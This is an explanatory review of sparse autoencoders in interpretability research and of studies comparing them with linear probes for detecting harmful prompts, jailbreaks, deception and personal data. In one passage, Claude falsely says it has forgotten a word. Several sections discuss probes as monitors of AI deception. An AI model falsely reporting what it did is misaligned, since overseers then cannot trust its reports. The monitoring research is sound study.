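# How the 2025 negative results on sparse autoencoders changed interpretability research

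## What sparse autoencoders are and why researchers invested in them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by analyzing its internals. In 2023 and 2024 they became the field's main tool, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all trained very large ones. In early 2025 several studies compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods mostly performed better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then publicly moved most of its effort to other research, and researchers have since disagreed about how much the results prove and what to work on instead.

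### Activations and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual picture, in which each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

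Neurons are the units that do the computing inside a layer. Working out what each neuron stands for mostly fails as a way to understand a model, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An older image model has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

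The leading explanation is superposition. This theory assumes that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations rather than as a single neuron. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, and the features interfere with one another only a little as long as few are present at any moment. Most features are rare enough for this to work (very little text is about the Golden Gate Bridge). Any single neuron then takes part in many directions, which would explain why it responds to unrelated concepts. Evidence from toy models supports the theory, though Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who relied on it in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, conceded that it "still isn't that tested".

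Bricken and colleagues first tried to build models without superposition by forcing most neurons to stay silent during training, in the extreme case all but one at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small calculation shows why. Take a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors the neuron that fires for two features. So the group turned to decomposing models that were already trained.

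### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation **x** into a much longer list of numbers, one for each latent, where a latent is one unit of the SAE's learned dictionary:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is either off or on to some degree. The decoder holds one direction in activation space for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

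$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b* to make the following loss small over billions of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE should give up for sparsity. Training uses no human labels. Researchers hoped that if a model builds its activations from a few features at a time, the SAE would minimize this loss by finding those features.

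In a made-up three-dimensional example, the activation is (1.2, 1.6, 1.0) and the SAE has six latents, each with a direction of length 1. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the decoder's offset is zero. For each latent, the encoder multiplies the activation and the direction coordinate by coordinate, sums the products, subtracts 0.1 and applies ReLU.

| Latent | Direction | Match with the activation | Encoder output |
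|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.16 | 0 |
| 6 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |

Two of the six latents are active. The decoder computes 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.14, 1.52, 0.9), which differs from the true activation by (0.06, 0.08, 0.1). The squared error is 0.02. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56, so the loss is 0.58. If latent 1 means "bridge" and latent 2 means "French", someone can read this activation as mostly bridge, with some French and a small remainder that the latents don't explain.

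The example also shows a known defect of the L1 penalty, which is that it makes the learned values slightly too small. Values of 2 and 1 would rebuild the activation exactly, but the loss would be 0.60, slightly higher than in the example. Two later designs avoid this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the TopK SAE, whose encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty. The JumpReLU SAE, which Google DeepMind used, gives each latent its own threshold and penalises the number of latents that are on (the L0) rather than their size.

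Mathematicians call this kind of problem dictionary learning, and there are more powerful algorithms for it than SAEs. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly because SAEs scale to huge datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find structure that the model itself can't use, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as simple as a layer of the model.

### Giving latents their labels

The latents in a trained SAE are numbered but not labeled. To label latent 31,164,353, for example, someone has to read the text on which it fires and notice that it is all about the Golden Gate Bridge. With millions of latents, nobody can do this by hand, so researchers use a language model, a practice they call automated interpretation. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude examples of text with the latent's activity on each token and asked for an explanation. They then gave Claude only the explanation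 and new text, and asked it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values over 540 tokens for each latent, and an explanation with a high score presumably captures at least part of what makes the latent fire.

Latents scored higher than neurons on this test, and also in a blind test in which one of the paper's authors rated 162 latents and neurons at different strengths of firing. The median rating for neurons was 0, which meant he could not form a guess. The median for latents was 12, and he considered anything above 8 fairly interpretable.

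The scores have weaknesses. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" is too broad but still scores highly, because the usual scoring does little to penalize breadth. Templeton and colleagues easily showed that the bridge is almost always present when the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires strongly, but found it much harder to measure how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. For the bridge, they only spot-checked the opening sentence of its Wikipedia article in several languages, and the latent was the most active one every time. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team called automated interpretation useful but warned that it might introduce systematic biases.

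A deeper difficulty is that nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, so nobody can count how many of them an SAE found, or how many of its latents correspond to nothing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in the 2025 post announcing Google DeepMind's change of course, doubted whether a set of "true concepts" exists. Bricken and colleagues had also left that question open, but they had reasons to think that SAEs were picking up something in the model and not merely sorting text. They found a latent for Arabic script whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of its counterpart in a second model, trained from a different random start. When they randomly shuffled the first model's weights and trained an SAE on the result, most of the latents, apart from those for single tokens, made no sense to them. This is evidence that latents are not arbitrary, but it doesn't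 establish that they are the right units. That stronger claim is hard to defend because learned latents have faults. For instance, one concept may split into several latents as the dictionary grows.

### Probes, steering and how to test them

Researchers could detect concepts in a model's activations long before SAEs. The standard method is the linear probe. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, record the model's activations on them, and fit a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum is high when the concept is present. To detect harmful requests, for example, they train a probe on a few thousand prompts labeled "harmful" or "harmless". They also call this a dense probe because it can use every coordinate.

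A sparse SAE probe is the same kind of classifier, but it uses only a few of the SAE's latents instead of the raw activation. Smith and colleagues tried harmful-intent probes with one latent and with about twenty. The two methods are closely related, and Jørgensen and Hansen prefer to think of an SAE as a large set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

Researchers often compare classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

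A probe can score well on data similar to its training data for the wrong reasons. Smith and colleagues noticed that their harmful and harmless prompts came from datasets with different formatting, including whether prompts ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned to detect the brackets instead of harm. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test checks for this by using a different kind of data. For example, researchers train the probe on prompts with some jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals) and test it on jailbreaks it has never seen. This test matters most for safety work, because nobody can collect examples of every jailbreak in advance. SAEs also seemed likely to have an advantage on it, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less able to rely on accidental differences like the brackets.

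Steering means changing what a model writes by editing its activations while it runs. To steer with an SAE, researchers encode the activation, set one latent to a chosen value, decode, and add back the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the rest of the activation stays the same. In the example above, raising latent 2 from 0.9 to 5 changes (1.2, 1.6, 1.0) to (1.2, 1.6, 5.1), and the text should become much more French. Steering doesn't require an SAE, because it can use any direction, including one from a linear probe or from the difference between two sets of activations.

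### From a toy model to GPT-4

*Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, studied a very small transformer (the standard design for language models), with a single layer and 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activations and focused on one with 4,096. They found latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew, none of which corresponded to a single neuron. Cunningham and colleagues independently reached similar results at about the same time. Researchers did not yet know whether these results would hold in a large model.

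*Scaling Monosemanticity* answered much of that in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then in commercial use. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the 34 million latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Many of the rest were striking. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another fired on mistakes in computer code, from misspelled variables to division by zero. When the researchers forced this latent high, Claude reported an error in code that had none.

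The group also found latents for deception, flattery, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned against reading too much into their existence, since a model trained on many novels will have learned to represent concepts like betrayal. The public paid more attention to steering. When the researchers held the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

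In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and reduced the share of dead latents to 7%. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The SAEs have over 30 million latents in total and cover every layer of the two smaller models. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Scaling up SAEs and studying their basic science were the two main goals of DeepMind's interpretability team in 2024, and the team released Gemma Scope so that researchers without that much computing power could contribute. In 2025, Google released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 family and adds transcoders, related dictionaries that approximate a layer's computation (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*,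 2026).

### What researchers hoped for, and how they kept score

Lieberum and colleagues hoped SAEs would help detect and fix hallucinations, explain unexpected behaviour, and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic hoped for a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that behaves well in training will still do so once people use it. Two practical arguments for SAEs over linear probes supported these hopes. First, training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but a single training run yields millions of directions, whereas a probe needs a new labelled dataset for every concept. Second, an SAE can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. For example, when the Anthropic group asked Claude to "forget" a word, Claude falsely answered that it had. The group found that a latent for inner conflict was active just before the answer, and turning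 that latent up made Claude say that it could not forget.

Templeton and colleagues compared SAEs with probes on a small scale. For a few concepts, they took the handful of examples that had led them to a latent and computed a probe direction from the same examples by simple subtraction. They could not make sense of the text that activated these probe directions, and steering with the directions mostly failed. This result favours SAEs when examples are very scarce, but it doesn't show how SAEs would compare with a probe trained on a proper dataset. Templeton and colleagues wrote that whether the advantage would be compelling in practice "remains to be seen", and that they had not rigorously compared their steering with other methods.

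Researchers usually judged SAEs by a measure internal to the method, which was how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. They often also put the reconstructed activation back into the running model and measured how much worse its predictions became. The result of that test depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with deleting the activation altogether, OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 preserved 98.2% of performance. Gao and colleagues thought that comparison too flattering, so they also reported that GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

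Researchers knew these measures were proxies. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a metric that would show whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory; a year later, Lieberum and colleagues still saw no consensus. Gao and colleagues pointed out that even a useless SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly, because with an unlimited dictionary and one active latent at a time, it can assign a separate latent to every activation without explaining any of them. They also ran a test closer to practical use. On 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, the best single latent beat the best single coordinate of the residual stream. A single coordinate is a far weaker baseline than a linear probe, which can use all the coordinates at once.

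## Detecting concepts: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Researchers hoped that SAE probes would beat linear probes when the test data differed from the training data, or when there was little training data. They did not expect SAE probes to do better on data similar to the training data, because a linear probe learns directly from the labels, whereas an SAE learns its latents without labels and fails to reconstruct part of every activation.

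Smith and colleagues expected "harmful intent" to be a short combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, each represented by one latent or a small group of them. A sparse probe limited to a few meaningful latents has far fewer ways to fit accidental patterns, like the brackets in DeepMind's prompts, than a linear probe on Gemma 2 9B, which can weigh roughly 3,500 coordinates. The sparse probe should also need fewer examples, because far fewer latents are active on a token than the activation has coordinates.

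Two groups tested this prediction in early 2025. They were not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda belonged to both.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues released *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* in February 2025 and published it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July. They collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some of the tasks only require a probe to notice a phrase such as "living room". Others require it to determine whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. The researchers ran most of the experiments on Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

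For each text, the researchers took the activation on the last token at layer 20 and ran it through an SAE. They then ranked the latents by how much their average value differed between the positive and the negative training examples:

$$d_i = \left| \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} f_i(x_j) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} f_i(x_j) \right|$$

Here *T*₁ and *T*₀ are the two sets of examples. The researchers kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of those latents into a probability. As baselines, they applied five methods to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after reducing the activations to their main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

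With several SAE probes and 113 datasets, some SAE probe will win somewhere by luck. The researchers therefore measured how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available, in a test they called the "quiver of arrows". The practitioner trains every method, picks the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and measures that method on test data. The researchers ran this procedure with and without SAE probes and compared the test scores. Adding SAE probes can lower the test score. For example, if logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the practitioner would choose the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test data.

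Under ordinary conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers weren't surprised, because a linear probe trained on plenty of good data leaves little room for improvement. They had more hope that SAE probes would help in four harder conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result |
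|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0 to 50% | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test data of a different kind, for 8 datasets | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

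Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so it makes little sense to use them to choose a method. There, the group instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the other conditions, the selection procedure picked SAE probes, sometimes on as many as 40 datasets, but they didn't raise the average.

Covariate shift is the condition closest to the original prediction. The researchers translated some of the texts, swapped historical figures for cartoon characters in others, and used two existing test sets designed to be unusually hard. On the "living room" task, a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. A reader could not have predicted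 this from its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms". Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent, by contrast, fired in every language that Templeton and colleagues spot-checked.

The group also tested whether the SAE probes relied on irrelevant latents. They took eight latents for each of three tasks, asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank them by relevance, and dropped the least relevant. On two of the tasks this raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, which recovered only a small part of the loss. The bigger problem was that even the relevant latents, like the one for "living room", were narrower than the concept being detected.

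Kantamneni and Engels had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion. "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", their post from a two-week research sprint, tested SAE probes on over 60 datasets. The probes beat the best baseline in 27% of combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, they did so on more than 40% of the datasets. Kantamneni and Engels later changed the title and added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative".

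Part of the reversal comes from a change of metric. The post counted how often SAE probes won, which doesn't show how large their losses were. The paper measured their average gain, on almost twice as many datasets. Subhash and Josh had already noticed that with very few examples, SAE probes had both the largest wins and the largest losses. They later built better baselines for the case studies that had impressed them, and most of the SAE probes' advantage disappeared. The change in the label-noise result is harder to explain, because the post used an SAE with a million latents and the paper used one with 16,000.

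Some of the paper's choices favoured the baselines. The researchers used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there. If a model represents a concept cleanly only at another layer, using layer 20 hurts a sparse probe more than a dense one, which can still combine many weakly related coordinates. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that choosing among several SAE probes also raises the chance of picking one that only looks good on the validation data. They checked this by comparing the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probes still did worse. They also conceded that even a dictionary of the model's true features might improve on ordinary probes only a little.

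Newer SAE designs have not changed these results much. The group compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduced a design that beat the available alternatives on the classification tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but improved on them only marginally on the 113 datasets.

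A good score for a single latent can also mislead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained some SAEs with core parts fixed at random values. The best single latent in these SAEs still classified text about as accurately as the best one in a fully trained SAE. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

### Detecting harmful requests

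Smith and colleagues studied one task in more depth, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They worked with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model. A prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing it. The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The OOD set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, and its jailbreaks did not appear in the training set. The team also placed alarming text inside harmless requests, such as a request to count the words in that text, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting dangerous vocabulary.

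| Probe | Training data and similar data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC about 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Much worse, and unable to fit even the training data | Worse than the linear probe, though close in some cases once the SAE had seen chat data |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 to 0.002 below the linear probe on the activation | 0.048 below it, or 0.039 with an SAE fine-tuned on chat data |

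The probes with about 20 latents learned the training data almost perfectly but lost accuracy on new jailbreaks, which is what the team had expected the linear probe to do.

The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on web-style text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own replies, so the team worried that the SAEs might have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversation. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. The two approaches worked about equally well, and fine-tuning closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

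This experiment tested one concept in one model, and the linear probe was so nearly perfect that an SAE probe could at best have matched it. The result is therefore good evidence that linear probes can handle new jailbreaks, but weaker evidence about how SAEs would do on a task where linear probes struggle. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the linear probe did, and suggested that AI companies could already use such probes for cheap monitoring.

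Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, got a similar result for detecting deceptive behaviour. According to Smith and colleagues, Apollo's researchers tried SAE probes while writing *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), and the linear probes did better.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The last row of the table points to one cause of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction can use every active latent, so limiting the probe to a few latents can't explain why it did worse. The reconstruction must have lost some of the information the probe needed.

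Write the activation as the reconstruction plus the error, **x** = **x̂** + **e**. For a linear probe with direction **w**,

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

A probe on the activation can use both the reconstruction **x̂** and the error **e**, while a probe on the reconstruction can use only **x̂**. A linear probe on the latents is also limited to **x̂**, because the decoder builds **x̂** from the latents alone. If the evidence for a concept is in **e** and the latents don't duplicate it, no SAE probe can recover it, however many examples it is trained on.

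The made-up SAE from the previous section illustrates this. It turned the activation (1.2, 1.6, 1.0) into latent 1 at 1.9 and latent 2 at 0.9. Adding a third concept at a low strength of 0.08 along latent 3's direction, (0.8, −0.6, 0), changes the activation to (1.264, 1.552, 1.0). The dot product of the new activation with latent 3's direction is 0.08, but the encoder subtracts 0.1 and ReLU sets the negative result to zero. Latents 1 and 2 keep their values, so the SAE gives the same output as before. A linear probe along (0.8, −0.6, 0) gives 0 for the old activation and 0.08 for the new one, so it can distinguish them.

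In DeepMind's experiment, the loss was tiny on familiar data and about twenty times larger on out-of-distribution data. This is probably because the training prompts contained several clues to harmful intent, so a probe didn't need the ones the SAE had dropped. Fewer of the remaining clues would have worked on unfamiliar prompts.

A concept can show up in the error even when the SAE has captured it. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 Anthropic study by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, found that a classifier trained on the error alone did about as well as one trained on the latents or on the full activation. Their SAE used an L1 penalty, which makes latent values too small, and they suspected that this left a remnant of every active latent in the error. The made-up SAE has the same defect. Its error on the original activation was (0.06, 0.08, 0.1), which is 0.1 times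 the "bridge" direction plus 0.1 times the "French" direction. DeepMind's comparison avoids this problem because it measures how much worse a probe does once the error is removed.

### Why the sparse probes may have failed

Smith and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise holds only for the training examples, spurious correlations hold for all data of the same kind, and true signal also holds for other kinds of data. Both types of probe classified new data similar to the training data almost perfectly, so neither had learned much noise. The SAE probes must therefore have relied more on spurious correlations, and the team offered several explanations for this.

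Harmful intent may not be a short combination of simple concepts, in which case a sparse probe would fail even with a perfect SAE. The team thought this could be a basic flaw in the method, since people want to detect concepts like harmful intent and an SAE that can't isolate them is of limited use. Alternatively, they thought the concept might be vague and depend on the labeller's values, although it would then be odd that a linear probe generalises so well.

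Alternatively, the model may well use a few simple concepts, but the SAE has learned them badly or has no latent for some of them, so the probe has to use latents that only roughly match them. Better SAE training might fix that.

The SAE may also represent spurious patterns just as well as meaningful ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not favor the meaningful ones. If so, removing the irrelevant latents should help. But the team had already removed many spurious patterns from the data, and Kantamneni and colleagues gained only a little when they pruned latents.

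Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these causes contributed. They also became unsure of the experiment's premise that an ideal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data.

Artificial data can separate some of these explanations, because researchers who generate the activations know the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained linear probes on such data to detect 4,096 of the known features. The probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect). Every target was a simple feature by construction, so vague or complicated concepts can't explain the gap. The probes did have an advantage, since they learned from two million correctly labeled activations.

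Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, investigated which part of the SAE was at fault. They made artificial activations from known concepts and kept certain combinations of concepts out of the training data. A concept might appear with a second one in training but with a third only in the test. They compared the SAE's encoder, which estimates the active latents in one step, with FISTA, an older algorithm that searches a given dictionary of directions for the best sparse combination for each activation. With the true dictionary, FISTA gave an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. It did not do meaningfully better than the SAE's own encoder when given the SAE's dictionary, because many of the SAE's directions were substantially wrong and a better search couldn't correct them.

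The researchers conclude that the problem is how SAEs learn their dictionaries, not the idea of sparse features. They also argue that when a model packs many concepts into few dimensions, a linear probe can fit the combinations it has seen and fail on new ones. In the artificial tests with up to 500 concepts, classical dictionary learning with FISTA scored 0.92 on new combinations, against 0.83 for the linear probe. With more concepts, it scored lower than the probe because, like the SAEs, it could no longer learn a good dictionary.

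Barin-Pacela and colleagues then repeated the comparison on eight text-classification datasets with real models. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, SAE probes and linear probes both averaged 92.21% accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, the linear probe averaged 95.62% and the SAE probe 94.63%. The SAE probe did worse on seven datasets and about as well on the eighth. Classical dictionary learning averaged 95.79%, only slightly better than the linear probe. These datasets have no held-out combinations of concepts, so nobody yet knows whether the predicted weakness of linear probes matters in real language models.

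### Where SAE probes did better

In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAEs had a small advantage in detecting prompts related to bioweapons, though they asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. They trained the SAEs on data with extra biology text and the classifiers on synthetic prompts. On synthetic test prompts, classifiers using SAE latents did about as well as those using raw activations, or slightly better. On a dataset the researchers called "human", the classifiers using raw activations did better. They also tested synthetic prompts that they had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. On these, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. This was the most interesting result, because it was the kind of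 advantage originally predicted for SAEs.

The advantage depended on max-pooling. The researchers took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of looking only at the last token, which helps if the telltale word comes early. Max-pooling suits latents because each one is supposed to represent a concept, so a high maximum indicates that the concept appeared somewhere in the prompt. The coordinates of a raw activation have no such meaning, and max-pooling them works poorly.

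Kantamneni and colleagues replied with a baseline that can also use the whole prompt. Their attention probe learns two directions, **q** and **v**. The first determines how much weight each token gets and the second what to read from it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Kantamneni and colleagues compared last-token and max-pooled SAE probes on a random subset of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines included attention probes. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from reading more tokens, which doesn't require an SAE. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues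 didn't have Bricken and colleagues' dataset of translated and encoded prompts, so their reply doesn't directly address that result.

In DeepMind's experiment, max-pooling helped only slightly. Smith and colleagues think Gemma collects information about whether a prompt is harmful at the token that ends the user's turn, so a probe on that token misses little of it.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI confirmed Anthropic's finding on a much larger model, GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with about half a million latents and tested probes for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes beat probes on the raw activations. But the raw-activation probes read only the last token or took the maximum over tokens, so the objection about attention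 probes applies here too. The SAE probes also worked best with about 1,000 latents, far more than the handful of concepts a person could check.

When there was computing power to spare, Tillman and Mossing preferred to add a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and train a linear probe on the activations that followed. This method needed fewer examples than SAE probes and generalised well. They recommended SAE probes for monitoring systems without enough computing power to run the model a second time.

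Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and examined why such results conflict. They agree that stronger baselines shrink the advantage of SAE probes, but they point out that the studies on both sides used pooling, so pooling alone can't explain the conflict. Settling it would take a comparison that holds the model, data, choice of latents and type of classifier fixed.

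The best evidence for SAE probes in practical use comes from a commercial project. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for personal data, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, in messages to the AI agent of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. To protect privacy, the team could train only on synthetic messages, but the detector had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. They ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers to judge whether each token was part of any personal data. The SAE probes caught more of the personal data in the real messages than ordinary probes or attention probes did, although the team had tuned the attention probes extensively. Rakuten then deployed the SAE probes, and Goodfire believes this was the first time a company had used SAEs as a safeguard for a language model.

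However, ordinary probes did better than the SAE probes on English-only data from the training distribution. The team also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to do the detection by itself. It caught as many items as the SAE probe when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of a name or address, and more when it only had to cover half. The SAE probe was between 10 and 500 times cheaper than asking a large language model to judge the messages, but an ordinary probe on the same model would save just as much.

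Goodfire offered several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than those others had tested. Its SAE had only 32,768 latents, and a larger dictionary might have split concepts into pieces that generalise less well. The task required a decision on every token, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues had classified whole prompts. Much of the data was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support.

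Language may be the most informative of these differences. Goodfire trained its SAE on a mixture that included Japanese, and Anthropic trained its SAE on extra biology text. Kantamneni and Engels said their latents failed in French because the Gemma SAEs were trained mostly on English. SAE probes seem to have their best chance when the SAE was trained on plenty of data like that of the task. This weakens the practical argument that a single training run serves every purpose, though adding chat data helped only partly in DeepMind's experiment. Goodfire also sells interpretability work, and outsiders can't easily repeat its comparison because the test messages are private. Even so, Goodfire found that SAE probes had an advantage under label noise, including on English data, whereas the 113-dataset study had found none.

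### Finding flaws in datasets

SAEs were more clearly useful for checking datasets. A researcher can see what an SAE probe relies on by reading the labels of its latents and the texts on which they fire. Smith and colleagues did this with an early version of their data and found that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

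They cleaned the data and trained both kinds of probe on it. The linear probe in their main comparison therefore benefited from the SAE. Without the cleaning, it might have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on the OOD prompts.

Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for academic formatting instructions pushed their bioweapons classifier toward labeling a prompt harmless. When they added such instructions to harmful prompts, the classifier missed almost all of them. The same wording also caused the classifier on raw activations to misclassify harmful prompts, so the latent had exposed a flaw in the training data that affected both classifiers. When the researchers instead looked for misleading phrases by inspecting individual coordinates of the raw activations, the phrases they found were far less effective.

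That comparison has the weakness described earlier, because a single coordinate means little by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues made a better comparison, with ordinary linear probes, in two case studies. In one, the task was to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. A single latent had an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran a linear probe trained for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The tokens it scored highest were also mostly punctuation, so the simpler method revealed the same flaw in the dataset.

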